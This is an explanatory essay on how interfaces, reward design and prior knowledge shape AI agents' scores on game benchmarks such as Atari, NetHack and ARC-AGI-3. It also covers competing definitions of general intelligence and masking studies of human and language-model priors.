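# Prior knowledge and interfaces in game benchmarks for AI agents

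## What does a game score measure besides the player?

A game benchmark is a game or collection of games that researchers use to measure and compare AI programs, called agents. The researchers decide in advance how many games each agent plays, how long it may play and how to turn the result into a score. The score depends on how well the agent plays, but also on what the researchers gave it to play with.

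An agent plays a game in a loop. The game software sends the agent an observation, which is a description of the current state of the game. The agent chooses an action, and the software carries it out and returns a new observation and a reward, a number for how much the action gained. This repeats until the game ends, and the score is usually the sum of the rewards. In *IntroToNetHack*, a notebook for entrants to a 2021 competition, eric_hammy wrote the whole loop in seven lines of code. Those lines don't specify what the observation contains, which actions are available or what earns a reward. Someone has to decide these things, and the decisions about observations and actions make up the interface, which is everything that passes between game and agent.

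Three benchmarks supply most of the examples that follow.

The Atari benchmark uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected software that imitates the console to the loop above, so an agent can use the joystick and button in dozens of games such as Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. Many of these games have no ending, and doing well means collecting points.

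NetHack, first released in 1987, is a roguelike, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and permanent death. To win, or "ascend", the player must lead a hero down more than 50 levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back out and offer it to the hero's god. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced the interface that most AI research on the game has used.

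ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of small puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal. The foundation designed the games so that prior knowledge, meaning whatever an agent knows before its first move, should help as little as possible. An agent beats the benchmark if it completes games it has never seen in as few actions as people need.

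A side experiment in *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based discovery games, suggests how much the form of a game can matter. *DiG-bench* recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible, using short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the same model scored 0.40% on games that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private. The comparison is loose because some of the spatial logic was lost in the rewriting, the private games are harder than the public ones, and ARC-AGI-3 scores fall steeply with every wasted move. Based on its own tests, the foundation also thinks models can perceive the grids well enough but lack the right strategy. Still, replacing the grids with text probably removed some of the difficulty.

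### The routes by which help reaches an agent

Help can reach an agent by at least seven routes.

- The observations. An Atari agent may receive the screen, or it may receive the 128 bytes of memory in which the console keeps the state of the game. The full NetHack interface supplies more than a human player gets from the terminal, as *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) points out. An interface can also withhold things. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* describes common set-ups in which the agent cannot see the game's menus, so it may open one by accident and then press keys inside it while trying to walk.
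- The action set. The smallest step a game accepts is a primitive action, such as one key press. Throwing a dart in NetHack takes three of them: the throw command, the letter of the item and a direction. A programmer can bundle the three into one ready-made action, or go much further and supply a skill such as "explore this level", which may carry out hundreds of key presses. The agent then has fewer decisions to make and fewer ways to get them wrong.
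- The rules, or a simulator. A simulator is a copy of the game that an agent can query without playing. The Atari software can save the exact state of a game and restore it later, so an agent with access to those commands can try a move, look at the result and take it back.
- The reward and other hints. The Atari software keeps count of the lives left, and some researchers end a training game whenever the agent loses one. The agent then learns that losing a life is bad well before its score would show it. In NetHack the usual reward is points, and points are an imperfect guide to winning. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, put the minimum score for an ascension at 12,200 and the average for ascending human players at 6.98 million. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent that wants points can stay near the entrance and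 kill them. ICLR Blogposts proposes rewarding the agent for each new square of the dungeon it sees.
- Hand-written strategy. This is hand-coded knowledge: rules that a programmer wrote into the agent. AutoAscend, the program that won the 2021 NetHack competition, consists of such rules.
- Earlier training. Learned knowledge comes from data or from play. NetHack has a large wiki, many strategy guides and a public archive of over five million recorded human games, and a language model has probably read a good part of the written material before its first move. At the other extreme an agent may start tabula rasa, with no earlier training and no built-in strategy.
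- Memory and tools. A language model plays through a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and passes on its moves. The harness in *VISTA* (2026) tells the model to keep its current understanding of the game in one file and to use a second file as a scratchpad.

Researchers have long known that these choices affect scores. Küttler and colleagues asked anyone reporting a NetHack result to state the character played, the game options, the permitted actions and any hand-coded action sequences. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that methods for evaluating Atari agents had become so varied that they raised concerns about what the results meant.

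Most of these factors can affect a single result. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, in what Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes is the first recorded win by a language model. The model played through a terminal, where it could send actions in batches, use helper code for tedious jobs, keep notes in files and consult outside material, including the game's source code. It had also written the harness. Kenny, who ran the attempt, had spent months trying to build a good harness by hand but wrote none of the code this time. The model won on its third try. It was a full victory in the actual game, but one win is not enough to determine how much the source code, the helpers or the model's earlier reading contributed.

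### One NetHack turn in four versions

The observation is the easiest route to examine closely, because a single moment of play can reach an agent in very different forms. eric_hammy printed the opening turn of a game in which the hero is a Tourist, one of the weakest characters. (The choice of character matters a good deal by itself. In the first experiments with the NetHack interface, agents averaged 738 points as a Monk and 11 as a Tourist.) The hero stands in the corner of a small room:

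```
-----
|@.%|
|f..+
+...|
|...|
-----
```

The @ is the hero, and the f directly south of it is a pet kitten. Dots are floor, the % is food, each + is a door, and the other marks are walls. A person at a terminal sees this map in colour, with a welcome message above it and two lines of status below.

An agent may receive each turn as an image of the screen. MiniHack's *Observation Spaces*, the documentation of a toolkit for building small NetHack tasks, describes a version that draws every square of the map as 16 by 16 pixels. The map has 21 rows and 79 columns, so with three colour values per pixel, each image contains about 1.27 million numbers. Before it can play, the agent has to discover that the image consists of squares, that the same shape means the same thing wherever it appears, and that one of the shapes represents the agent. A network with no prior training has to learn this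 from examples, whereas people who can read do it without noticing.

A grid of characters removes that work. The agent receives one number per square, such as 64 for @ and 102 for f, and a second grid holds the colours. It still has to learn what the characters stand for, and some are ambiguous. The letter f covers every cat from kitten to tiger. Colour distinguishes some of them, but a kitten, a housecat and a large cat are all white. The % symbol marks food but doesn't show which kind.

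NetHack also has its own internal codes, called glyphs, with a separate number for each kind of thing. A kitten is 32, and a tame one is 413. A list of 25 other numbers replaces the status lines and gives, for example, the hero's position (column 46, row 7), hit points (10 of 10), gold (200 pieces) and the turn (1). The agent no longer has to identify anything or count squares to find its position. But it has to learn what every code implies, since the number 413 doesn't show that the creature is friendly or that it is the same kind of animal as 32. The network that Küttler and colleagues trained had to learn a separate description for each of 5,991 codes.

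Finally, the agent can receive the turn as English. A language wrapper, software that sits between the game and the agent, translates the codes into short phrases. Its PyPI page, *Nethack Learning Environment Language Wrapper*, shows examples such as "tame kitten adjacent northeast". The kitten in this room would come out as "tame kitten adjacent south", which tells the agent what the animal is and that it is tame. But the agent no longer gets a map. Distances become words like "near" and "far", and to walk to the door, the agent has to reconstruct the room from a list of phrases. That may be why *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) gives its language model both the English description and a character map.

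How much the English helps depends on the agent. To a network trained from scratch, the word "kitten" is as arbitrary as the number 413, while a language model can connect it with what it learned in training about kittens and about pets in NetHack. The same change of interface can therefore help one agent a little and another a lot, and an experiment with only one kind of agent will not reveal this.

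Many successful NetHack players look after their pet carefully, but no version of the turn contains advice, so an agent has to get that idea elsewhere.

### Input and the source of knowledge

Research on games distinguishes agents by the input they get and by whether their knowledge came from a programmer or from training, and people often merge these two distinctions. A pixel interface gives the agent only the screen image, as a human player would see it, while a symbolic interface gives it text, numbers or named objects.

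Researchers use the word "symbolic" for both a game's observations and the kind of agent that plays it, which causes much of the confusion between the two. Küttler and colleagues call NetHack's grids of codes a symbolic observation space. Hambro and colleagues call a bot symbolic if it works without a neural network. By their usage, the network that Küttler's team trained is a neural agent, although all its input is symbols.

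All four combinations exist. DQN, the neural network that made the Atari benchmark famous, learned to play from screen images. The agent in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also starts from raw frames, but it had no training: it follows written rules for splitting each frame into regions and keeps a map of the states it has already visited. (An ARC-AGI-3 frame is technically a grid of colour numbers. It belongs with the images here because no object in it has a name.)

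| | Learned knowledge | Hand-coded knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel interface | DQN (Atari) | Graph-based exploration agent (ARC-AGI-3) |
| Symbolic interface | The trained network of Küttler and colleagues (NetHack) | AutoAscend (NetHack) |

Many agents draw on both hand-written rules and learning. The best entry with a neural network in the 2021 NetHack competition, from the team RAPH, used hand-written rules to decide when to eat, explore or fight, and a trained network to do the fighting. Training data can also carry a programmer's knowledge into an agent that has no hand-written rules. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) describes a language model trained on 500,000 stretches of NetHack play, all taken from 10,000 games played by AutoAscend. The resulting agent counts as learned, but the play it learned to imitate came from rules that AutoAscend's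 programmers had written.

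## What would a game have to measure to count as a test of general intelligence?

Whether such second-hand knowledge counts against an agent depends on what researchers want the score to show. If they only want to know how well a program plays NetHack, it doesn't matter where its strategy came from. But people often use game results to support the larger claim that an agent has some kind of general intelligence, and that claim needs a definition. No definition is generally accepted, and the two that matter most for games treat prior knowledge in nearly opposite ways.

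### Performance in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed and reduced them to one idea: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is whatever an agent interacts with, so every game is one. Their formula is:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)     summed over all environments μ in E
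```

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent is simply a rule that chooses the next action from the history of everything it has seen and done.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and μ is one of them. The total reward in each can never exceed 1, so no environment counts for more just because it hands out more points.
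- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, from its first move onwards.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string has no such shortcut.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

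An infinite list of environments cannot have equal weights, so Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence should be preferred. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

Universal intelligence gives complex games almost no weight. If the shortest description of a game takes 1,000 bits, which would be very little for a commercial video game, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to the agent's total, a decimal with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which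 action was rewarded after which observation ranks higher, because it can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. By this standard, no single game, however difficult, can establish general intelligence.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large random sample of environments instead. Legg and Veness attempted a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and warned that turning the definition into a test is not straightforward.

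K also depends on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If that machine had a very short instruction for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments and Deep Blue would rank near the top. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the machine can reorder agents, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. Some readers reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the emphasis on many environments but not the appeal to Occam's razor.

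The formula includes the rule the agent follows but not how the agent acquired it, so it has no term for prior knowledge. It also leaves out computing power. Legg and Hutter did this on purpose, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Faster learners do score higher, because they lose less reward while learning, but an agent that already knows the game loses none. Prior knowledge of an environment therefore raises Υ, and the only limit on this effect is that knowing one game changes one tiny term.

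### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

If a person plays chess well, we can infer that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give them skill through prior knowledge or training data. A program could store the right action for a huge number of situations and, in a new one, use the action stored for the most similar situation. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while hardly generalising. One real example he gives is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the battle game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

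Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that involve something new. Each task contributes roughly this much:

```
value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)
```

The result is an average over a chosen range of tasks, and "value" is a subjective weight for how much we care about each task. "Skill" is the level of play that counts as solving the task. The other three quantities refer to the solution, which is the shortest program that reaches this level.

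"Priors" is the share of the solution that the agent's starting state already supplies, between 0 and 1. "Experience" is the relevant new information that practice offers the agent, as a multiple of the solution's length. Repeating information adds to this total only if the agent has not yet absorbed it, so a slow learner's total rises more. "Generalisation difficulty", also between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution still to be found by someone who has both the agent's starting state and the simplest program that would have handled the practice games perfectly. If it is 0, the test requires no adaptation.

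Whether a situation counts as new depends on whose knowledge we consider. Chollet defines system-centric generalisation as a system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered. Developer-aware generalisation also requires that the system's developer has not encountered them. The stricter test is necessary because a hand-written program often has no experience before its first game, although its programmer may have studied the game for years. Every NetHack dungeon is new to AutoAscend, for example, but the people who wrote its rules knew how the game works.

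Randomly generated levels are therefore not enough. Chollet criticizes CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two benchmarks that use such levels, for only testing agents on new samples of a familiar game. Developers who have the level generator can also produce as much practice material as they like. He proposes that an independent arbiter create variants of a game with new kinds of play, keep them secret from the developers and measure how much practice the agent needs to reach a fixed level of skill. For example, an agent trained on Dota 2 might have to learn a rival game such as League of Legends. ARC-AGI-3 takes much the same approach, with private games and action counts.

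Chollet also rejects ranking all agents on one universal scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but is no use on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. He would therefore compare machines with humans on tasks that humans can learn, starting from similar priors. He takes these priors from Core Knowledge, the basic notions of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and elementary geometry that psychologists ascribe to all humans from infancy. People learn language, the meaning of arrows and the concept of a cat later, so a fair test would avoid them.

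This definition is no easier to calculate than Legg and Hutter's, since it relies on the same kind of shortest-program length. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors because measuring priors exactly is impractical, and he concedes that the list of innate human priors is still an open question. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

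### Three agents with the same score

Suppose three agents reach the same high score in a new arcade game. The first needed 50 games of practice and the second needed 50 million. The third reached that score in its first game because a programmer had written a strategy for it. The numbers below are invented, and value and skill are both set to 1 for all three agents.

| Agent | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Chollet's result |
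|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 games | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 million games | 0.1 | 90 | 0.5 | about 0.006 |
| Written strategy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner needed a million times as much practice, but its result is only about 90 times lower. Experience counts information rather than games, and I assumed that the slow learner needed to see everything relevant 100 times. (A difficulty of 0.5 is generous to it, since 50 million games would leave little of the game unseen.)

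The agent with the written strategy gets zero because it started with the whole solution and had nothing left to generalise, which makes the numerator zero. Its priors and experience add up to 1, as they do for the fast learner, so the denominator doesn't explain the difference between their scores.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the agents' ranking on this game depends on when we start counting rewards. If we count from the first game, the agent with the written strategy ranks first, since it earns high rewards from the start, and the slow learner ranks last. If we count only after training, all three are equal. Their universal intelligence could still differ enormously, because it also depends on how they would do in every other environment. The fast learner would probably do better in those environments than the agent with a strategy for one game, but their equal scores after training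 are not evidence of this.

A count of practice games can mislead too. A language model that had read a guide to the game might also need only 50 games, but it would have started with much of the solution. Its low count would make it look like the fast learner, although it was closer to the agent with the written strategy.

### The case for judging performance alone

Some researchers think this accounting does not belong in a definition of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds convincing conversations by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, and many people feel that it would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works inside, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that a general system need not solve problems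 as humans do, but must cover the full range of them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions, including one that ties human-level AI to the ability to automate most paid work.

The performance view is appealing because a person who hires an expert cares about the work and wouldn't mark the expert down for having studied. Under Chollet's formula, a program gets no credit for performing superbly on a task it already knows. The difficulty with the performance view is the range of tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a list of tasks never ends, and that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting the definition without having what the definition was meant to capture.

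I think the two sides disagree more about definitions than about benchmarks. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Legg and Hutter can ignore how an agent got its skill because their measure already includes its performance in every environment. A real benchmark covers a few dozen games at most, so any claim about general intelligence is a prediction about games outside it. That prediction depends heavily on whether the agent learned quickly, practised for thousands of years or followed a programmer's rules.

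### Should developers build knowledge in?

A separate dispute concerns how to build capable agents. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) describes an agent's abilities as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. DeepMind had described its Go programs, including AlphaZero's predecessor, as learning tabula rasa. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that the programmers had supplied the rules, the board layout and a method for searching through future moves. He thought DeepMind's older Atari agent came closer to a blank slate, but even its network had a built-in ability to recognise the same pattern anywhere on the screen.

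Marcus is clearly right that these agents were not blank slates, but his evidence that built-in structure explains their success is weaker. He infers that the Atari agent would have failed at Go, and suspects that DeepMind tried it and never reported the result, but he has no experiment showing this. The Go programs also offer little support for most of his list of ten things that AI might need from the start, including objects, causality and individuals that persist over time. Marcus admits that, as far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for the built-in knowledge that helps across many kinds of task.

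Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research, with chess and Go among the main examples. Researchers build their own understanding into a program, which helps at first, but the gains level off and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes it. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computing. Available computing power hardly changes within a single project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and search and learning benefit from it.

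Sutton's evidence is a set of historical cases that he chose, without any controlled comparison. His claim about "the long run" also has no end date, so a hand-written program that leads today does not count against it. His argument predicts that such programs will lead for a while, which is a good reason not to read a high score from one as progress towards general intelligence.

Marcus and Sutton overlap on search through future moves, which Marcus counts as built-in structure and Sutton counts as a general method, so each can cite Go as support. They disagree about building in knowledge of the world. Sutton warns against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", and objects are the first item on Marcus's list. Chollet sided with Marcus on this in 2019, when he argued that general AI systems should have Core Knowledge built in.

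The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days with *A Better Lesson*. He argues that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in a different place: people design the network and collect and label the training examples. He says a fair comparison of two approaches should count all the resources each one uses.

Language models have made that objection harder to avoid. Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton as saying in September 2025 that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". I disagree with *Game over for pure LLMs*, in which Marcus took Sutton's doubts about language models as a sign that he had changed sides. Scientific American reports that Sutton still stands by the bitter lesson and thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic parts to today's systems is probably a mistake. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and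 Khurram Javed*, he now aims for agents that keep learning from their own experience instead of from us. Sutton thinks language models take too much from humans, while Marcus thinks they have too little built-in structure.

Marcus still favors systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, which Belle and Marcus (2026) call the most promising path in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. That is some evidence that such methods are useful now, but Sutton would expect this too, so it doesn't settle whether they will still be needed later.

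GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win is just as hard to assign to either Sutton's or Brooks's side. The model wrote its own harness, which fits Sutton's advice to let general methods find the structure. But it also drew on human writing and the game's source code, so Brooks could fairly ask how much of the human work had only moved from the harness to those sources.

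## How much of human play depends on prior knowledge?

Brooks's demand to count all the resources also applies to human players, whose scores are the usual baseline for game-playing programs. A person who opens an unfamiliar game already knows that keys open doors and that fire is dangerous. Researchers use a method called masking to estimate how much this knowledge helps. They redraw a game so that the knowledge no longer applies, keep the rules and layout the same, and measure how much worse people play.

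### One platform game, redrawn

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser game in which a small figure climbs ladders and jumps past spikes and pink monsters to fetch a key and reach a door. Any fatal mistake restarts the game. They modelled it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that had been very hard for learning programs. For each version of their game, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal.

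Several versions hide "affordances", meaning what the player can do with an object, such as stand on it or climb it. The table gives the averages.

| Version | What changes | Minutes | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Odd ladders | Ladders look normal but need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings masked | Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
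| Affordances masked | Textures like those of platforms and ladders fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings reversed | Monsters look like coins, the key looks like spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Similarity masked | Affordances masked, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden | Meanings masked, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
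| All of these object cues masked | No visual cue is any help | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes.

Hiding what objects were made it harder for players to know what to do first. Nearly everyone in the original game took the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Misleading appearances slowed players even more, as they took almost two minutes longer when the key looked like spikes than when it was a plain block.

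Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior knowledge is that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike, and then by knowledge of meanings and affordances. They point out that infants acquire these abilities in roughly the same order. The ranking is less certain than it seems, because some versions of the game removed more than one kind of knowledge. Masking meanings added 2.5 minutes to completion time, and hiding the objects as well added another 3.4. Masking affordances added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity as well added another 2.9. On these figures, similarity matters no more than affordances.

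The combined effect is larger than the sum of the four separate slowdowns, which would put the fully masked game at about 13.5 minutes instead of 20. People can evidently make up for one missing cue with another until all of them are gone. Even 20 minutes is probably too low, because many players quit before finishing, although Dubey and colleagues had raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said that memorising the level was the only way through.

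Prior knowledge can also make people play worse. In another small game, a robot and a princess stood in a space with hidden rewards. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### The same pictures without the knowledge

Redrawing a game might simply make the screen harder for anyone to read. To rule this out, Dubey and colleagues needed a player without prior knowledge. Their main game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so they made a smaller one in which a robot must reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played a redrawn version and needed two minutes and 6,500 actions.

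A neural network that started with no prior knowledge needed about 4 million actions to solve the game with either drawing. The game gives a reward only at the end, and a standard learning method was still far from solving it after 10 million steps. The successful network therefore used curiosity-driven learning, which adds a reward for situations the network failed to predict.

Redrawing makes little difference to this learner because it doesn't know in advance what any picture means. It learns that fire is dangerous only from the robot's deaths, and it needs about as many deaths to learn the same about a plain orange square, provided each kind of object keeps a consistent look. People take longer after the redrawing because they recognized the original pictures and can't use that knowledge with the new ones.

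The one exception was that the network needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the built-in pattern recognition that Marcus had pointed out in DeepMind's Atari agent. The control is also limited because it used the small game, and its averages include only successful runs, so they would not show whether masking made more runs fail.

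### Building the knowledge into a program

If prior knowledge makes people fast, a program that has similar knowledge should be fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested this with an agent called EMPA. "Theory-based" refers to the intuitive theories that people use to understand objects and other agents. The programmers gave EMPA these assumptions:

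- Objects come in kinds, and all objects of one kind behave the same way.
- Some objects stay put, some move on their own, and some chase or avoid others.
- Objects affect one another only by touching. The effects come from a fixed list that includes pushing, destroying, picking up and transforming.
- The player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero.

EMPA does not know at first what each kind of object does. With only ten kinds of object, its assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games. It uses Bayesian inference to raise the probability of each set of rules that predicted what happened and lower the probability of the others. To learn more, it brings together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch. It then simulates the game using the most probable rules and searches for a winning sequence of moves, with small internal rewards for reaching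 subgoals and getting closer to them.

Tsividis and colleagues compared their program with 300 people on 90 simple arcade-style games, most with four to six levels. Twenty people played each game. Both people and programs saw every object as a plain coloured block, so no player could be helped by recognising a key. The researchers measured learning efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step.

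EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and more efficient than people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and failed to win the other three within a million.

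These results show that the right knowledge can close most of the gap, but the knowledge fitted these games unusually well. The rules EMPA could consider came from the Video Game Description Language, in which the games are written, and it received objects and their positions directly instead of an image. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the world fits the agent's assumptions less closely. Knowledge of objects was also not enough without purposeful exploration. When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration with mostly random moves, it failed about as often as Double DQN.

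A later comparison suggests that a programmer need not supply this knowledge by hand. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models similar games as text, with objects named only by colour. People won 75% of the levels, EMPA 64% and Double DQN 28%. The language model that won the most levels, DeepSeek V3.2, won 65% without any training on the games, though its instructions included a general description of such games and hints about discovering rules. The limits on play also differed, as people had 60 seconds per level and the programs had a limited number of steps. Botos and colleagues note that every type of program had some head start, and that they could not control for what the language models had learned from their training text.

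### What a human baseline compares

The Atari game Frostbite shows how different these starting points can be. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) report that DQN trained for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached 96% of the gamer's score but also needed far more play. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched or beat the professional's average score within 20 minutes.

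A reviewer objected that people and DQN were solving different tasks, because people come to Frostbite with years of relevant experience and DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed. "People never start completely from scratch", they wrote, and they wanted machines to face the same task as people, which is to use old knowledge in a new situation.

Their answer is reasonable as a goal for research, but the objection still affects what a score means. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, more than 100 times as long as DQN's training. In that time, the person has learned about objects, falling and other people's goals. When a program reaches "human-level" play, its score matches that of someone with much less practice at the game and much more experience of everything else. The match is therefore weak evidence of which of them learns faster or would do better in another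 game. This applies to both Atari's human scores and ARC-AGI-3's human action counts, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are new to the players.

The human baseline also changes when a game is redrawn. In Dubey's small game, the curiosity-driven learner needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did with the original pictures, but only about 600 times as many with the redrawn ones. The gap roughly halved even though the learner had not improved. The baseline also depends on which people are tested. In tests for *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), ordinary players averaged 115 points in the Atari maze game Amidar, compared with 7,128 for the expert whose score researchers commonly use.

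### Masking what a language model knows

Unlike DQN, a pretrained model has knowledge that masking can remove. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o was given screens from Montezuma's Revenge and a list of actions. It correctly identified that it should fetch the key but consistently failed to reach it.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) applied Dubey's method to a model of this kind. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, viewed clips of another program learning to fetch a key and open a door, and selected those most worth learning from. The researchers then redrew the clips but left the learner's own input unchanged. Swapping the objects' pictures slowed learning. When random patterns replaced them, the learner did no better than with a standard method that used no vision model. Since nothing else had changed, the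 model's help must have come from recognising keys and doors.

Language models also do worse when the names in a game's rules are changed. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the formal rules of 35 games and asked for the exact position after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings, 58% with numbered placeholders and 52% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". As with Dubey's players, misleading meanings did more harm than missing ones.

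The strongest models lose much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every name in 360 planning puzzles with a random string. The puzzles included Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| Model | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
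| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Conventional planning programs, which treat names as arbitrary labels, solve the same number of problems either way. They serve as the control, like the curiosity-driven learner in Dubey's study.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised puzzles, including Sokoban, from their structure alone, so the masking may have failed to hide what the model knew. But recognition cannot explain most of its success, because the model recognised only four of the eight puzzle types, and masking reduced the number of puzzles it solved by seven in those four types and by seven in the other four.

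Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, found much the same with disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. In one, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a 3×3 grid whose rows, columns and diagonals are the winning triples. Most models played about as well as in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but they wrote more text per move as the disguises became harder. A measure that ignores the length of the reasoning would miss this increase, which resembles the extra minutes that Dubey's players needed.

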